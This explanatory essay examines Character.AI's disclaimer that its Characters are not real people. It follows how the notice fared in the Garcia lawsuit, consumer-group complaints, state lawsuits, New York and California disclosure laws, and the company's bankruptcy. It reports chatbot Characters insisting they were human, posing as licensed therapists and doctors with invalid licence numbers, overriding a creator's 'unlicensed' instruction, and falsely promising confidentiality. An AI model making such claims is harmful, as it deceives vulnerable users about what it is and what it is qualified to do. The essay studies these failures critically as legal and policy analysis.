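The notice is true, takes up one line and costs the company almost nothing. A service whose Characters claim to be human should tell its users the truth somewhere, whether or not this changes anyone's behaviour. Users who wonder whether a person is typing get an answer without searching a help page.

Most users may not need much more than an unobtrusive notice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), with 183 participants, found no significant overall effect of using a companion chatbot on people's social health. An average can conceal harm to a few users, but this result is evidence against treating every user as likely to be harmed. It is reasonable to show everyone an unobtrusive notice and add stronger measures for those at risk.

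The company never presented the notice as sufficient by itself. It announced the new wording alongside other measures, and its head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, told Roose that it was also expanding the list of terms that trigger suicide-prevention information for minors. It is fair to judge the notice as one part of that package, but this defence depends on the other parts dealing with attachment and crises, which the notice does not address.

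The disclaimer also does not help people outside the chat. According to Roose, Setzer's parents saw him withdraw into his phone but did not know that he had fallen for a chatbot. By April 2025, Character.AI had added a weekly report for parents of teenage users, listing how long their child spent on the service and which Characters the child talked to most. Common Sense Media welcomed the report but judged the company's protections for teenagers inadequate, and advised that nobody under 18 use the service.

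## How have courts and regulators treated the notice?

No court is known to have decided whether Character.AI's notice was an adequate warning. The Setzer lawsuit came closest, but the parties settled before a jury could hear evidence about the notice. State officials and consumer groups have since criticised it bluntly. New York and California now require such notices.

### The Garcia order

On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let nearly everything else proceed, including the two claims to which a notice could be relevant, failure to warn and FDUTPA. A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so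 Conway did not decide whether the company had deceived anyone or failed to warn them.

Failure to warn is a product liability claim, so the app had to count as a product. Conway held that it did, to the extent that the alleged harm came from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia also had to allege that the lack of a warning caused her son's death. Conway applied a Florida rule on causation, which she took partly from a 2009 case about a candle. Under that rule, a plaintiff who did not read the product's warning label or already knew the risk can't show causation, because a better warning would have made no difference.

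The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged a habit of heeding warnings, such as restricting her son's technology, using parental controls or reading the warnings that come with software. Conway knew of no authority for that requirement. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app and looked for other help if she had known its dangers.

This means the warning had to reach the parent. Garcia alleges that she and her husband did not know the true nature of the app before their son died, and they were very unlikely to learn it from a line inside his chats. Outside the app, a parent could see its age rating, which was 12 and over until August 2024. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the order, law professor Eric Goldman complained that Conway dealt with the claim in a couple of sentences. He also asked whether Garcia,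 as opposed to her son, would ever have seen the warning she wanted. That is a fair question about a notice on the chat screen, but a warning in the app store or at sign-up would have had a better chance of reaching her.

Conway's order did not mention the on-screen notice, and none of the defence arguments she described relied on it. This isn't surprising, since defendants generally can't win a motion to dismiss by offering their own evidence. The notice would have mattered later in the case. The company could have argued that Setzer, who ignored a one-sentence notice for ten months, would have ignored a longer one, or that he already knew the Character was not real. Garcia could have replied that the danger was dependence and sexual or manipulative conversation, and that a user can know a Character's words are made up without knowing about those risks. Her argument would have been stronger,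 because neither version of the notice mentions them. The argument that Setzer would have ignored any warning is harder to answer, although it would help the company little if the company had made its warnings easy to overlook.

### Why a Character's own words could count as deception

A FDUTPA plaintiff must allege a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. Because Garcia's claim resembled an accusation of fraud, she also had to identify the misleading statements precisely. Conway accepted two kinds of example: Garcia's allegation that the company developed and promoted Characters that insist they are real people, and her identification of Characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist" whose descriptions claimed expertise in particular treatments.

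The company objected that Garcia had not alleged that the deception harmed Setzer himself. Conway disagreed because Garcia had alleged that Setzer believed the Characters were real. But she noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist Characters were licensed. The claim that he was harmed therefore rested on anthropomorphic design, which the original notice addressed only weakly. The company introduced the revised notice months after Setzer died, so it could not have used the clearer wording to show what he had been told.

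Goldman thought both examples failed. He saw a Character's claim to be human as part of the content, not marketing, and a "Psychologist" label seemed to him more like gameplay than an offer of licensed services. This is persuasive for a detective who says he is human in the middle of a story, but less so for the label, which users see when they are choosing a Character, before they start playing. Garcia also alleged that the service often recommended such Characters, and a recommendation looks much more like marketing than a line of dialogue does.

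In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York settled in the same round. The parties did not publish the terms, so the public does not know whether the settlement requires the company to include any statement in its chats. No court will use Garcia's case to decide whether a true notice can cancel out a Character's false claim to be human. The 2025 order still stands, but it is one trial judge's reading of a complaint and does not bind other courts.

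### What investigators found on therapist Characters

Three weeks after the order, a coalition of 22 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission and every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board to investigate Character.AI and a similar service run by Meta. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) accuses both companies of letting chatbots pose as licensed therapists. It reports that a search for "licensed therapist" on Character.AI found around sixty therapy-related Characters besides the most popular ones. "Therapist", the Character on which The Verge had seen the professional warning, had logged 46 million interactions.

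When asked about its qualifications, "Therapist" claimed two counselling credentials. It refused to give a licence number, falsely claiming that its code of ethics forbade it. It also promised that anything the user shared was confidential unless a court demanded it. But Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company to use chats to train models, develop products and promote its services.

The authors then made their own Character, "Trauma therapist", and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. It still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number that the state's social work board had no record of. The test was somewhat leading, because the tester began by saying how glad they were to find a licensed therapist, and a model built for role-play tends to go along with the user's assumptions. But a person in distress could easily make the same assumption. The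 Character made the false claim despite its creator's explicit instruction, so a rule that governed only what creators write would not have prevented it.

The professional warning did appear on "Therapist", but in smaller type than the tagline claiming a licence. According to the Consumer Federation of America, it was on the screen only during the first exchanges. It was also missing from the e-mails that the service sent to draw users back, which had subject lines saying a therapy bot had messaged them. After the testers stopped using the site, they received e-mails promoting ten different therapist Characters, the last of them 18 days later.

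The company could have fixed these faults by keeping the warning on screen and repeating it in the e-mails. The coalition argued that even "robust warnings would not cure all the violative behavior", because the chatbots would still be making false claims about licences and confidentiality. It was clearly right about confidentiality, since the professional warning doesn't mention privacy. A user could accept that "Therapist" is software with no licence and still believe that the conversation is private. The coalition wanted the company to block such Characters altogether, and pointed out that it already blocked others, including Superman and Adolf Hitler.

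The complaint also quotes an accusation from a December 2024 lawsuit that the service had "purported disclaimers designed to not be seen". The quotation most likely comes from the Texas families' suit, which dates from that month. But the footnote cites a Florida state case numbered 2024-CV-12345, which looks like a placeholder, so the attribution is uncertain. Testers have shown that the notices were easy to miss, but no evidence known so far proves that anybody designed them that way.

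### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

The first state attorney general to sue the company was Kentucky's, on 8 January 2026, the same week the Garcia settlement was reported. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026), the state alleges that Characters "contradict, and therefore negate" the disclaimer when they claim to be genuine. It calls the October 2024 package, including the revised notice, insufficient and below industry standard, but doesn't specify the standard. It also faults the company for strengthening the wording on Characters called "psychologist" or "doctor" instead of banning them.

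Kentucky also alleges that the company never warned users or parents that chats could turn sexually explicit, violent or psychologically harmful, or that Characters would assure children that they were real. To meet that last objection, a notice would have to go beyond "not a real person" and tell users that the Character may claim to be human and that the claim is false. The state wants an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

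On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board asked a state court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence, a claim against which a disclaimer may count for very little. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", a Character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie raised the possibility of depression, said that assessing him for medication was within "my remit as a Doctor", and claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania, but gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the Character about 45,500 times.

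The board's account of this conversation mentions neither the revised notice nor the professional warning, and it may not need to. Garcia's claims depended on what somebody believed or would have done, so a notice could have affected them. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, however, the board can seek an injunction against unlicensed practice without showing that it injured any individual. The company could still argue that a Character under a disclaimer is playing a doctor and not holding itself out as one, and "You are her patient" does read like the set-up for a scene. That argument is harder to make about a precise claim to hold a state licence, with a number.

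Other companies' chatbots have done the same. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, repeated the investigator's approach on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. Chatbots on all five gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. Some states have gone beyond warnings and banned AI therapy chatbots. In November 2026, Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

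### Reminders required by law

Lawmakers have mostly continued to rely on disclosure for companion chatbots in general. New York's companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The table compares their rules on disclosing that a chatbot is not human with the wording Character.AI chose for its own notice.

| | Who gets it | When | What it tells them |
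|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's revised notice | Everyone in a chat | Fixed on the screen | The chatbot is not a real person; treat its words as fiction and don't rely on them |
| New York | Every user | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues | The user is not communicating with a human |
| California, general rule | Users of a chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human | No set interval | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
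| California, minors | Users whom the operator knows to be minors | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, by default | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |

New York and California both require the notification to be "clear and conspicuous". New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and Californians injured by a violation can sue for damages.

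The first clause of the revised notice already gives users the message that both states require. It is doubtful that a small fixed line is conspicuous enough, given how soon the Common Sense Media testers stopped noticing it. The notice fits New York's three-hour rule less well, because a line that is always on the screen doesn't notify users at the third hour. A separate reminder would be legally safer for the company, but some researchers fear that such interruptions could hurt isolated users.

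New York's interval is long enough that someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would see the message only once a day. Character.AI's own hourly notification was due sooner, but it was about time spent, not what the user was talking to. California's reminder for minors covers both.

California's general rule requires disclosure only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, so a company might argue that everybody knows what Character.AI is. The experiment in which nearly everyone recognised an unlabelled chatbot would support that argument, but a Character that answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks if it is human would weaken it.

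### Safeguards that a buyer could undo

California's three-hourly reminder had little practical use on Character.AI by the time the law took effect, because the company had ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Children who got around that limit with a false date of birth might not receive the reminder either, since the law requires it only for users the company knows are minors. New York's rule does not have this gap because it also covers adults.

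The company called the restriction an extraordinary step and more conservative than what its peers had done (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It was a bigger change than any rewording of the notice. Kentucky objects that minors kept access to other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenes between Characters, and that the company could reverse the restriction at any time.

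That objection became more pressing on 12 October 2026, when Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, a procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It cited high costs and potential liability from lawsuits. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice setting out what they wanted from any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the company's limits on minors as incomplete, voluntary and reversible by a future buyer.

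Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a news report on the filing, lists the states' conditions. They want a buyer to remove Characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, to stop misleading claims about whether Characters are human, and to check ages by a better method than having users type in a birthdate. The states had been negotiating such terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. Their filing reserves their right to object to a sale, but it is not a lawsuit and imposes nothing by itself.

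The dispute has since shifted to users' data. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of users' private chats, and Maryland's attorney general has urged the court to change the terms of the auction.

A buyer who kept the service running for New Yorkers would still have to tell them that they were not communicating with a human. Neither New York's disclosure rule nor California's would require the buyer to keep the rest of the revised notice, including its instructions to treat replies as fiction and not to rely on them. The company also voluntarily introduced the professional warning and the ban on open-ended chat for minors, and a new owner could drop them unless a court or another law required them.
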